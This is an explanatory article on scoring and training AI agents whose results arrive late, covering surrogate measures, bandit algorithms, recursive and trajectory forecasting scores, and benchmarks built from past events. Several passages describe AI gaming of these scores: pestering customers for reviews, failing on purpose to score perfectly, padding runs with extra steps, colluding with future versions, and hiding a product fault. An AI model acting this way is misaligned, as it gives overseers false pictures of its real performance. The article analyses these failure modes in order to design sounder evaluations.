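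*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, with the same pattern. At week six, 2 of the 24 monitored patients on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients given the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 given the placebo. The arrhythmia figures left out patients who had died, which could have made the drug look better. The lamp company would make a similar mistake if it surveyed only the customers who hadn't returned their lamps.

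### Impatient bandits

The surrogate index gives one estimate at a chosen date. A company that makes new decisions every day can revise its estimate as results arrive. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The goal was to recommend shows that people would keep returning to for 60 days, but a new show has no 60-day record.

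A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and gets the result only for the option it chose. This one represents each show's value as a probability distribution, with an expected value and a measure of uncertainty. The starting distribution comes from the listening histories of earlier shows. To make a recommendation, the algorithm draws a random value from each show's distribution and picks the show with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. It therefore sometimes recommends shows whose value is still uncertain.

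The paper's simplest case has one early result and one final result. Measure a show's value in standard deviations above or below the average show, and suppose that individual listeners vary ten times as much as shows do. Early and final results have a correlation of 0.8, both across shows and across the listeners of one show. After a week, 400 people have tried a new show and their average early result is 1.5. The new expected value is

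0.8 × 1.5 / (1 + 10²/400) = 0.96

The 0.8 accounts for the imperfect link between early and final results, and the division accounts for the variation among listeners. After 60 days, the same people's final results average only 0.5. The expected value then becomes 0.5 / (1 + 10²/400) = 0.40, and the early result is no longer used.

Suppose the only alternative is an older show with a value of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.10. The new show's share of recommendations would change like this:

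| Evidence about the new show | Expected value | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 24% |
| Early results | 0.96 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Final results | 0.40 | 0.45 | 26% |

The good first week wins the show more recommendations, and the final results take most of them away again.

In simulations with real listening data from 200 shows, this algorithm did almost as well as one that saw all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that used only whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices. When the researchers replaced the first algorithm's starting beliefs with uninformative ones, it did about as badly as one that waited 60 days for every result.

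Spotify then ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison system learned how well a show kept its listeners only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier. For recently released shows, using partial results increased listening days over the next 60 days by more than 50% per recommendation displayed. Across all shows the gain was 7%, although slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a new show. The live system ranked shows by expected value and didn't deliberately explore, so the experiment supports the forecasting method rather than Thompson sampling.

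Later work applies related ideas to choosing among language models. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) looks for the most accurate of several paid models and uses a free model's results on the same questions to reduce noise. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, choose a model for each incoming question. They observe the chosen model's real reward and use predicted rewards for some of the others. One of their algorithms pools real and predicted rewards, which speeds up learning if the predictions are good but can lead to worse choices if they are bad. Another adds a second learner that uses only real rewards, and gives more weight to whichever learner does better. In the worst case, it does about as well as an algorithm that ignores the predictions.

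That second design would suit a company unsure of its early measurements, but it depends on frequent real rewards. In both papers the real reward arrives immediately. With the lamp, the learner that used only real rewards would have nothing to learn from for a year.

### When the agent chooses what to improve

An agent can look for whichever early measurement is easiest to raise, whereas a podcast doesn't change its episodes to impress Spotify's algorithm and a drug's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial. Suppose an agent sells lamps, and in past launches each repeat buyer predicted $60 of extra profit and each five-star review predicted $100, because people review lamps they like. In a day, the agent could either fix a confusing product page and win five repeat buyers, or pester customers into leaving twenty five-star reviews. A projection based on those launches would add $300 for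 the repeat buyers and $2,000 for the reviews, even though the pestered customers may not like the lamp.

| A day's work | Predicted profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the page | 5 × $60 = $300 | $300 |
| Pester for reviews | 20 × $100 = $2,000 | 20 × $5 = $100 |

If a review obtained by pestering is really worth only $5, the better action gets the lower score. Like the half-price vouchers, pestering breaks the old link between the measurement and profit. Sigerson and colleagues give a similar example, which they call "metric gaming". A team sees that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days.

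Athey and colleagues recommend combining several early measurements. Clickbait, for instance, raises clicks but may not raise the time people spend on the seller's website. Combining measurements helps when the treatment is fixed, because each added measurement can capture another part of its effect. But if a measurement has too much weight for the effort it takes to raise, including it gives an agent another way to score well without earning more.

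An experiment with language models shows that optimizing an early measurement can worsen the long-run result, even without deception. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent supplies for 90 days. In early trials, they optimized a daily score for how well individual items were restocked. The score rose but the 90-day profit fell, because restocking each item separately didn't account for delivery fees, aging stock or the cash that all the items shared.

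The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B on final profit instead. They restarted recorded runs between days 60 and 85, let the model finish the 90 days, and rewarded it for beating the recorded profit. On a business it hadn't seen, the trained model lost $4,495 on average, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The trained model also kept its commitments to customers more consistently. The lamp company could use this training method only in a simulator.

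Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogate indices work well only for experiments similar to those they were built on, which is a problem if each retrained agent affects different measurements. They add that even a few long-run experiments are valuable for checking an index. The company could use its outcome audits to check its index and update the weights.

Impatient bandits would solve only part of the problem. When a launch reaches month twelve, its actual profit replaces the inflated forecast. But the forecast for the next launch still uses the old estimate of how reviews relate to profit, so the agent can benefit from the same kind of reviews again until the company updates that estimate.

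## Chains of short forecasts and scores for whole sequences

A company that scores its agent on a day-30 forecast normally has to wait until month twelve to check that forecast. It could get a first check on day 60 by asking for a new forecast and comparing the two. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Arun, proposed scoring forecasters this way.

The proposal is meant for a model that cares only about near-term reward. Suppose its developers always reward it soon after it answers. They can check a forecast about next week against reality, but they can only grade a forecast about next quarter on how convincing it looks. The model may then learn to forecast next week accurately but only to sound convincing about next quarter. Arun imagines such a model, Requiem, in August 2032. Its forecasts up to a month ahead are excellent. Its reasoning about the November election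 is more polished than its short-range work, but events soon diverge from it, including some that Requiem should have been able to predict. Requiem was capable of a better long-range forecast, but its training had never rewarded one.

Grading the reasoning doesn't always lead to the failure seen in Requiem. Chai and colleagues trained a forecaster on a research rubric, and it became more accurate, although some of its test events were only a day away.

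### Forecasting the next forecast

Recursive forecasting replaces the three-month forecast with three one-month forecasts. On August 7, the model predicts the forecast it will give on September 7. On September 7, it predicts its October 7 forecast, and only on October 7 does it predict the election result. The probabilities below, for one candidate's victory, are invented.

| Date | What the model forecasts | Answer | What the developers compare it with | Squared error |
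|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its September answer | 0.55 | September answer, 0.60 | 0.0025 |
| September 7 | Its October answer | 0.60 | October answer, 0.70 | 0.01 |
| October 7 | The election result | 0.70 | The candidate wins, 1 | 0.09 |

The developers can use the August answer, 0.55, as a three-month forecast and reward it after one month, but they still need the election result to score the October answer.

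This is close to temporal-difference learning, which also moves each estimate toward the next one, but Arun mainly wants to get better answers from a model that can already forecast well. The developers explain the scoring to the model and hope it will answer honestly even before any training, because honesty earns the most reward.

### Why honesty should pay at every link

The argument works backward from the election. In October, a proper scoring rule makes the model's true belief its best answer. In September, its best answer is the October answer it expects. If the October answer will be honest, that expectation equals the model's September belief, because honest forecasts don't drift. The same reasoning applies in August:

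best August answer = E[September answer] = E[October answer] = E[result]

Each expectation uses what the model knows in August. The election result is essential because without it, the model could answer 0.90 every month and match its own forecasts perfectly. Self-resolving markets have the same problem.

The argument assumes that on each date the model optimizes only the score for that day's answer. But the October answer also determines the score for September's. If a model optimized both scores, with a September answer of 0.60 and an October belief of 0.70, it would answer 0.65 in October. Leaving out the unavoidable uncertainty about the election, this cuts the combined error from 0.01 to 0.005. Arun mentions that a model might collude with its future versions, but is unsure how serious this would be.

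Current evidence suggests that models' successive forecasts are often far from honest in this sense. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave AI agents 100 programming tasks and had copies of the same model estimate each attempt's chance of success along the way. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway through and 17% at three quarters. It fell by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. When copies reviewed the finished work, their average estimate was 61%, while the true success rate was 27%.

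A chain that ended at the three-quarter mark would train the model to lower its first estimate from 58% to 17%, well below the true rate. If a later forecast is predictably wrong, the earlier forecast that scores best against it is wrong in the same way, and only scoring against the real outcome can correct both.

Agents can also revise their forecasts too little as new information arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had agents update their forecasts on 330 questions as three months of news arrived day by day. When five agents started from the forecasts of the weakest one, all improved, but not enough to do better than giving no forecasts. GPT-5.5's top answer was right 24.8% of the time when it updated its own forecasts daily, compared with 31.2% when it considered each question afresh the day before the question resolved.

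In a recursive chain, an agent that barely changes its answer gets very small errors at every link but the last. The developers could reduce this problem by hiding the agent's earlier answers from it. That would also make it harder for the agent to compromise between 0.60 and 0.70, since it would have to guess its September answer.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose the model also has a taste for optimism, worth b × p to it when it gives the answer p. If it expects the next answer to be m, then under Brier scoring it maximizes

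−(p − m)² + b × p

The best answer is p = m + b/2, so with b = 0.04 the model adds 0.02 to each answer. If the evidence supports 0.55 throughout, the model forecasts 0.57 in October. In September it predicts that October forecast and adds 0.02, which gives 0.59. In August it does the same and reaches 0.61, so the three-month forecast is 0.06 too high. For the lamp, a chain of monthly forecasts from day 30 to month twelve has eleven links, so the first forecast would be 0.22 too high.

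Arun notes that the bias grows linearly with Brier scoring but exponentially with logarithmic scoring, where the shift at each link is b × p × (1 − p). For an unlikely event, this shift gets larger as the forecast rises. If an event has a 2% chance and the bias is just strong enough to raise the first forecast to 4%, the forecast after three links is 8% with Brier scoring and about 14% with logarithmic scoring.

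That comparison makes logarithmic scoring look worse than it is. Logarithmic scoring penalizes errors about unlikely events heavily, so b has to be 0.52, rather than the 0.04 needed under Brier scoring, to cause the same first shift. With b = 0.04 under both rules, the logarithmic forecast reaches only about 2.3% after three links. The comparison therefore gives a developer worried about a fixed preference for optimism no reason to choose Brier scoring.

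Some errors don't accumulate. If the model lacks the skill to forecast the election, its October answer will be poor, but the earlier answers needn't add to that error. Training can also remove a bias that does accumulate, because the bias shows up as an average error at each link. If honest answers typically change by 0.10 in a month, about 100 questions are enough to detect an average excess of 0.02. The last link is harder to check because the result is either 0 or 1, so detecting the same excess there takes about 2,500 questions when the odds are near even.

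### What the method depends on

Someone has to measure the final outcome reliably. Arun gives the example of asking a model which AI auditing technique will work best, then testing the techniques on models with planted flaws. The model would have a reason to recommend the technique that best catches planted flaws, even if it misses real ones. The developers also have to keep control of the rewards until the end. If a model expects other AIs to take over and hand out the rewards, its best answer is whatever those AIs will reward, so the method is a poor way to forecast an AI takeover.

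The model also has to believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it suspects that it is in a test whose scores will never affect it, it may go back to writing whatever usually impresses graders. Arun thinks this could be a big problem for developers who haven't built a record of keeping such promises. Scoring only some of the answers might work almost as well as scoring all of them, and would cost less.

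Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true.

The same thing could happen to the lamp. Suppose the company advertises only if the forecast is at least 0.5. With advertising, the launch has an 80% chance of making a profit, and without it a 10% chance. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.1 would both be accurate, but their expected Brier scores differ:

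| Forecast | Company's decision | True chance of profit | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Advertises | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | Doesn't advertise | 10% | 0.09 |

The forecaster gets a better score by predicting failure, because failure without advertising is more certain than success with it. The company could prevent this by hiding the forecast from everyone making decisions about the launch until the profit is known. It could then use the forecast to score the agent but not to decide whether to advertise.

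The last condition is the hardest for an agent trainer to meet. Arun warns that the forecasts become much less reliable if developers train another system to raise them. Even an honest forecaster should raise its forecast when it notices a trick that will increase the measured profit, such as hiding a battery fault. Training on the forecast would therefore reward the trick, so recursive forecasting is better suited to comparing finished agents than to training them.

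Even if all these conditions were met, the method wouldn't help with a model whose goal is to please its readers rather than earn reward. Arun reports no experiments, and nobody appears to have tested the method by December 2026.

### Scoring every estimate against the outcome

When the outcome arrives soon enough, a developer can compare every forecast with it directly. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a way to do this for an agent that states its chance of success at every step. Their Trajectory Proper Score is

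TPS = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

F_t is the chance of success the agent states at step t, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. S is any strictly proper scoring rule, written so that higher is better. The weights w_t are positive numbers that the evaluator fixes in advance. By default they decline steadily (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three steps), because an early misjudgment can affect everything the agent does afterward.

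Suppose an agent states 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and S is the Brier score with a minus sign.

| Step | Weight | Stated chance | Contribution if the task succeeds | Contribution if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.60 | −0.080 | −0.180 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.70 | −0.030 | −0.163 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.90 | −0.002 | −0.135 |
| Total | 1 | | −0.112 | −0.478 |

Honesty is the best strategy because each estimate affects only its own term of the score. Whatever the agent reports at step 1, its best report at step 2 is its true belief at that point. All the weights are positive, so every step affects the score.

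Averaging the estimates before scoring them would give the agent a reason to misreport. In an example from the paper, an agent's true chance is 0.5 at the first step and either 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. If it honestly reports 0.5 and then 0.7, its average is 0.6, although the best final forecast is 0.7. It would score better by exaggerating the second report to 0.9, which brings the average to 0.7.

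The proof also requires a fixed number of steps. If the evaluator divides the weight equally among all the steps the agent takes, the agent can improve its score by adding pointless ones. Suppose it estimates 0.50 twice, finishes the job and then estimates 0.99. If the work succeeds, its average squared error is about 0.17. If it repeats the last estimate seven more times before submitting the work, the average falls to about 0.05.

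Raghu and colleagues tested the score with one model, Gemma 4 31B. On Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent mostly estimated its chance of success at 90% to 100%, but it succeeded in 44% of 201 runs. They then recalibrated its estimates using success rates from other runs, which lowered estimates of 90% to 33% and estimates of 100% to 47%. This barely changed how well the estimates ranked successes above failures. A common measure of that ranking, on which 0.5 is chance, went from 0.623 to 0.611. But the logarithmic version of the new score rose from −6.35 to −0.68.

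The size of that increase depends partly on how the researchers handled estimates of 100%. A logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for claiming 100% and failing, so they treated 100% as 99.9999%, which limits the penalty to 13.8. With the Brier version, the score rose from −0.543 to −0.243. Both versions show that the original estimates were badly overconfident and that the recalibrated ones were hardly better than stating the overall success rate every time, which would have scored −0.69 on the logarithmic rule and −0.247 on the Brier version.

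### Runs that stop before the outcome

Many runs end without a result because the agent uses up its budget. Scoring only the finished runs leaves out what may be the hardest tasks. Raghu and colleagues instead score an unfinished run using q, the probability that it would have succeeded if it had continued. Each term becomes

w_t × [q × S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q) × S(F_t, 0)]

Suppose the agent in the three-step example has to stop after step 2, having stated 0.60 and 0.70. If q is 0.70, its score is −0.180. Scoring this way keeps honest forecasts optimal for the steps the agent completed, but someone has to estimate q, so the evaluator is relying on a projection again.

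The simple alternative sets q to zero, which counts every unfinished run as a failure and lowers the score in the example to −0.343. It also changes the agent's best report to its chance of succeeding within the budget. If the agent has a 70% chance of eventual success, but 30% of those successes would come after the budget runs out, its best report is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

The researchers could measure q for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several searches. They took 100 runs that had reached the seven-step limit and restarted each up to ten times from where it stopped. Among the 87 with enough usable restarts, the average success rate was 24%. About two thirds never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. The simple score, which counts the runs as failures, was −0.469 for the agent's recalibrated estimates, compared with an exact score of −0.574, so it made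 the agent look better. The simple score made the agent look worse for its original, overconfident estimates.

The same effect appeared in 308 runs on WebShop, a simulated online store, of which 145 had reached the 30-step limit. Counting those 145 runs as failures raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, although the agent's forecasts were no better. Its recalibrated estimates of the chance of success averaged 0.38, and the logarithmic rule subtracts only 0.48 when a run given a 0.38 chance fails, less than the average loss on finished runs. With another set of estimates, which averaged 0.70, including the unfinished runs lowered the score by 2.07.

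Both versions assume that the reason for stopping gives no further information about the likely result. A budget fixed in advance can meet this condition. The researchers excluded another 192 WebShop runs that ended because the agent produced unreadable output, since such errors probably mean it was struggling. If the lamp company stopped launches because they looked unprofitable, it would break the condition too. If it stopped one on day 90 because its budget had run out, it would have to estimate q, since it can't restart a real launch ten times.

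### Rewarding an agent for its own estimates

The Trajectory Proper Score measures how well an agent predicts its success, so an agent can get a perfect score by failing on purpose and predicting a 0% chance of success at every step. An agent that truthfully reports a steady 60% chance of success averages −0.24 with the Brier version. Raghu and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to train the part of a system that produces estimates, while the system's policy stays fixed, and warn against using it alone to reward the policy.

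Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found a way to train both together. Before each action, their agent predicts what will happen and states its chance of success, q. At the end of the run, the researchers reward each estimate with

Y − (q − Y)²

An honest agent with a 60% chance of success expects a score of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, while one that fails on purpose gets 0. More generally, an honest agent with a chance q of success expects a score of q², so it gains by making success more likely.

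Zhang and colleagues also use q as a reward at each step, so that the agent doesn't depend entirely on the final result. Rewarding an agent for its own confidence is risky. If the confidence and accuracy rewards applied to the same words, saying 0.70 instead of an honest 0.60 would raise the confidence reward by 0.10 and lower the accuracy reward by only 0.01. The researchers avoid this by using the accuracy reward to train the words that state the estimate and the confidence reward to train the agent's reasoning and actions. The agent could still learn to reason in a hopeful tone that raises later estimates, until the accuracy reward corrected them.

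In their tests, using the full method instead of ordinary reinforcement learning after the same earlier training raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 49.1% to 50.6% on search questions and from 28.4% to 29.5% on competition mathematics. The full method adds several rewards, so these gains don't show how much the confidence reward contributed. The tasks also had known answers, so the researchers could correct the estimates at the end of every run, but a lamp agent trained this way could collect eleven months of reward for its confidence before the first correction.

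## Waiting for the outcome, or testing on the past

If the company withholds the reward until the accounts close, an agent can't earn eleven months of credit for misplaced confidence. The drawback is the wait, which a forecasting agent can sometimes avoid by practicing on past events whose outcomes it doesn't know.

### Training on outcomes that arrive later

Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster this way in *Future-as-Label*. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events due after that date. The model, Qwen3-32B, received a question and articles from before the cutoff, reasoned about them and output a probability p. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to determine whether the event had happened. It had no access to the forecast, so the forecaster could not influence its verdict.

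With y = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the reward was

y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

A forecast of 0.80 scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The researchers kept forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, so the lowest possible score is about −6.9. GRPO compared four attempts at each question, which cancels the loss they all share when an outcome is surprising.

The 5,120 training questions had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test questions had later dates. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in every column.

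| Forecaster | Brier score, 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error | Brier score, 500 generated questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

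The trained model beat one seven times its size. Part of the gain may come from learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that about 30% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. If these 293 questions are typical, answering 30% every time would score about 0.21. The untrained model did worse than that and the trained model did better, so the trained model learned more than the base rate.

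### What a late reward costs

This model only read the articles it was given. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search the live web, so training had to wait for real events. Every evening, the system collects up to 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The agent researches each question and gives a probability, and the system stores every step. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, attaches a reward to each stored attempt and updates the model. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

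Outcomes are noisy rewards, however long the wait. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and one attempt forecasts 0.30 while another forecasts 0.90. If the event happens, the accurate forecast gets a log score of −1.20 and the inaccurate one gets −0.11, so training favors the inaccurate one. Over many such events the accurate forecast scores better, averaging −0.61 against −1.64, but about three updates in ten still favor the wrong forecast. Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. If the true chance is always 70%, it takes about 340 questions before a forecaster who says 70% leads one who says 60% by two standard errors on the Brier score. FutureWorld can gather that many questions in a day, while the lamp company would need to finish 340 launches.

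A late reward also reflects the decisions of an older version of the agent. In FutureWorld, that version is only one day of training behind. In the lamp example, the profit in month twelve results from decisions by a model that the company has since retrained many times. If the old agent sent vouchers and the current one puts free gifts in the box, training on the profit figure can teach the current agent to avoid vouchers, which it no longer sends, but the figure provides no information about gifts.

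Waiting for outcomes also favors questions that resolve quickly. Han and colleagues' system asks only about the next day, for example whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain two-degree range. Adding slower questions would take a long time to correct this. A trainer who asks ten next-day questions and ten one-year questions every day will, after six months, have about 1,800 answers to the next-day questions and almost none to the one-year questions.

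The few slow questions that resolve early are a misleading sample. Suppose the company starts 100 launches, of which 20 go bankrupt within six months and 50 make a profit by month twelve. Nobody can declare a launch profitable until the year is over. If the company trains at month six on every launch with a known result, it sees 20 failures and no successes. To avoid this, it has to leave out the early failures until the whole group reaches month twelve.

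### Testing on a frozen copy of the web

Waiting is even more inconvenient for developers testing small changes. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, describes the problem in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). If it changes its agent's prompt today, a live tournament takes a few months to show whether that helped, and by then the news, the questions and the competing agents have all changed. FutureSearch therefore uses "pastcasting", in which agents forecast past events from web pages saved before the answers were known. This gives immediate scores that are still based on real outcomes.

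To write the questions for Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), Bosse and colleagues had AI agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts in autumn 2025 and propose 14,073 questions due to resolve by the end of the year. Other agents rejected those that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four wrong, so a test that uses real outcomes can still record some of them incorrectly.

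FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question while it was still open. When an agent searches, the system queries a live search engine, drops every result for which it has no saved copy, and writes new summaries from the saved text. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) reports tests of four models on the 1,417 questions that passed a further check. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the four, 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143), GPT-5.4 (0.151) and Grok 4.20 Beta (0.165). FutureSearch's combined forecaster scored 0.119. Forecasting 29% for every question, which was the share of yes answers in the original set, would score about 0.21.

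The researchers could also find out why one agent beat another, because a test on past events, unlike a live one, can be rerun with one part removed. They gave all four models the same research summaries and no search tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro then took the lead with a score of 0.141, and Opus 4.6 dropped behind it with 0.153 (lower is better). Opus 4.6's earlier advantage had therefore come from finding better evidence.

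The study also shows that a single bad score is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Human forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst results, some chosen for raw inaccuracy and others because the combined forecaster had done much better. They found a significant reasoning error in only 24. In one, the agent put the chance of a Nigerian university strike at 72% because a union leader had threatened it, but overlooked the leader's remark that the union would meet again before deciding.

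The third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions, some of which ask for a number. Its score extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts. These are the five best entries on FutureSearch's leaderboard, which does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Agent | Score (lower is better) | 95% interval | End of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined forecaster | 0.116 | 0.109–0.123 | includes Claude Opus 5 |
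| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.113–0.128 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.125–0.139 | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.135 | 0.129–0.141 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.137 | 0.131–0.144 | February 2026 |

The two Claude models ran with a very high reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra with a low one, so the table doesn't rank the models at their best. Testing this way is fast but can be expensive. One full test on an earlier set of 1,907 questions cost about $2,000, or more than $6,000 with the newest models at maximum effort.

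To build a frozen collection, someone has to save the pages while the questions are still open. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoids this by using an existing news archive to build a test for almost any past date. Its benchmark, FABench, contains 287 questions to be answered as of July 1, 2026. Agents can search 20 million news pages that a web crawler captured before that date. They can also search the live web, but another model first reads each page and withholds any that contain later information. This model isn't given the question or its answer, so it can't favor pages that support the correct answer.

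GPT-6 Astra came first with 58.4 on the Brier Index, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were all within 1.2 points of it. Research helped every model, by 3.4 points on average, and the models that read the most pages gained the most. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but with them it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the best three models scored slightly above the market. That is too few questions to outweigh the much larger body of ForecastBench evidence that agents rarely beat the market price.

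### How the answers leak in

A test on past events is less reliable when the agent can find information from after the question opened. Ordinary search engines often let such information through, even when the developer asks only for older pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

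Some of the pages had changed since publication. A search about North Korean missile tests returned a 2017 database that its owners had updated through 2023. A 2016 article on the same topic contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. Omissions can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

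The researchers then gave the model gpt-oss-120b pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly. In normal use, the leaking pages would be mixed with dozens of others, so the typical distortion is probably smaller.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much leaked facts influence a forecast. It splits a model's explanation into separate claims, finds the date when each became public, and weights each claim by how much it moved the forecast. On questions that resolved after all three models' training had ended, 17% to 19% of the weight still fell on claims from after the forecast date when the models used date-filtered search, compared with under 1% without search. The paper's remedy, TimeSPEC, checks every claim, searches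 again to replace the ones that fail, and bases the final forecast only on those that pass. It cut the share to between 3% and 4%. On older questions, where models could also remember the answers, TimeSPEC's Brier score was 0.003 to 0.015 worse than that of unchecked search, but some of that difference presumably came from leaks that had inflated the accuracy of unchecked search.

FABench has a different safeguard, a news archive that holds only pages captured before the forecast date and so can't leak. Searching the archive alone gave agents about four fifths of the full benefit of research, so whatever the reviewer missed on the live web can explain only a small part of the scores. Wang and colleagues also rank archive results without a modern search engine, whereas BTF-2 keeps the live engine's order, which can push a page to the top because of something that happened later. In an example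 from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently features the city's virology institute.

#### What the model remembers

Cutting off the web doesn't help if the answer was in the model's training data. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 from BTF-2 because its training data ran a month past the end of the questions. *Pitfalls* warns that a developer's stated cutoff is only a guide, because later data can enter through fine-tuning, and recommends a buffer of a few months. The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff.

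Even a partial memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.40 without any memory of the outcome, and the event happened. Its squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.70, the error falls by 75%, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule that a memory that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the squared error.

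Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage doesn't work. Evaluators compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and suspect memorization if it does better on the earlier questions. But a model's knowledge of the period just before its cutoff also gives it a legitimate advantage, which fades with time. They tested five leading models using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. They prove that evaluators can't distinguish memorization from fresh knowledge using scores alone, however many they have.

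Their remedies use outside information. Recent knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the training cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff points to leakage. Alternatively, an evaluator can run a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved, and subtract its change in accuracy over the same period from the first model's. This correction is valid only if both models benefit about equally from recent knowledge.

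Memorization is a concern for Claude Opus 5, BTF-3's current leader among single models, because its training data runs to May 2026 and the questions date from late April and May. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that May, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. Its lead was also no larger on the questions that resolved soonest. Given Zhang and Stadie's result, the timing evidence alone would prove little, but together with the failed recall test it makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation for the lead. FutureSearch acknowledges that knowing more about spring 2026 may still have helped.

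#### Which questions get into the test

The choice of questions can reveal answers even to an agent with no memory of events and no web access. *Pitfalls* gives the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If an evaluator uses that question in 2025 because its answer is already known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test set, and 10% in another, had a similar flaw. The remedy is to use a question only when every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

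FABench doesn't fully meet this standard. Its deadlines run as late as 184 days after July 1, but the first release includes only questions that settled by mid-September. A question with a December deadline could qualify only if the event had happened or become impossible by then, which gives an agent that knows the test's date a reason to lean toward yes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible.

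An agent can also top a leaderboard by gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 0.50 each time and scores 0.25. A forecaster that treats one candidate as certain to win scores either 0 or 1. Its average score is worse, but it takes first place half the time. Testing on several periods with different forecast dates makes this gamble much less likely to work.

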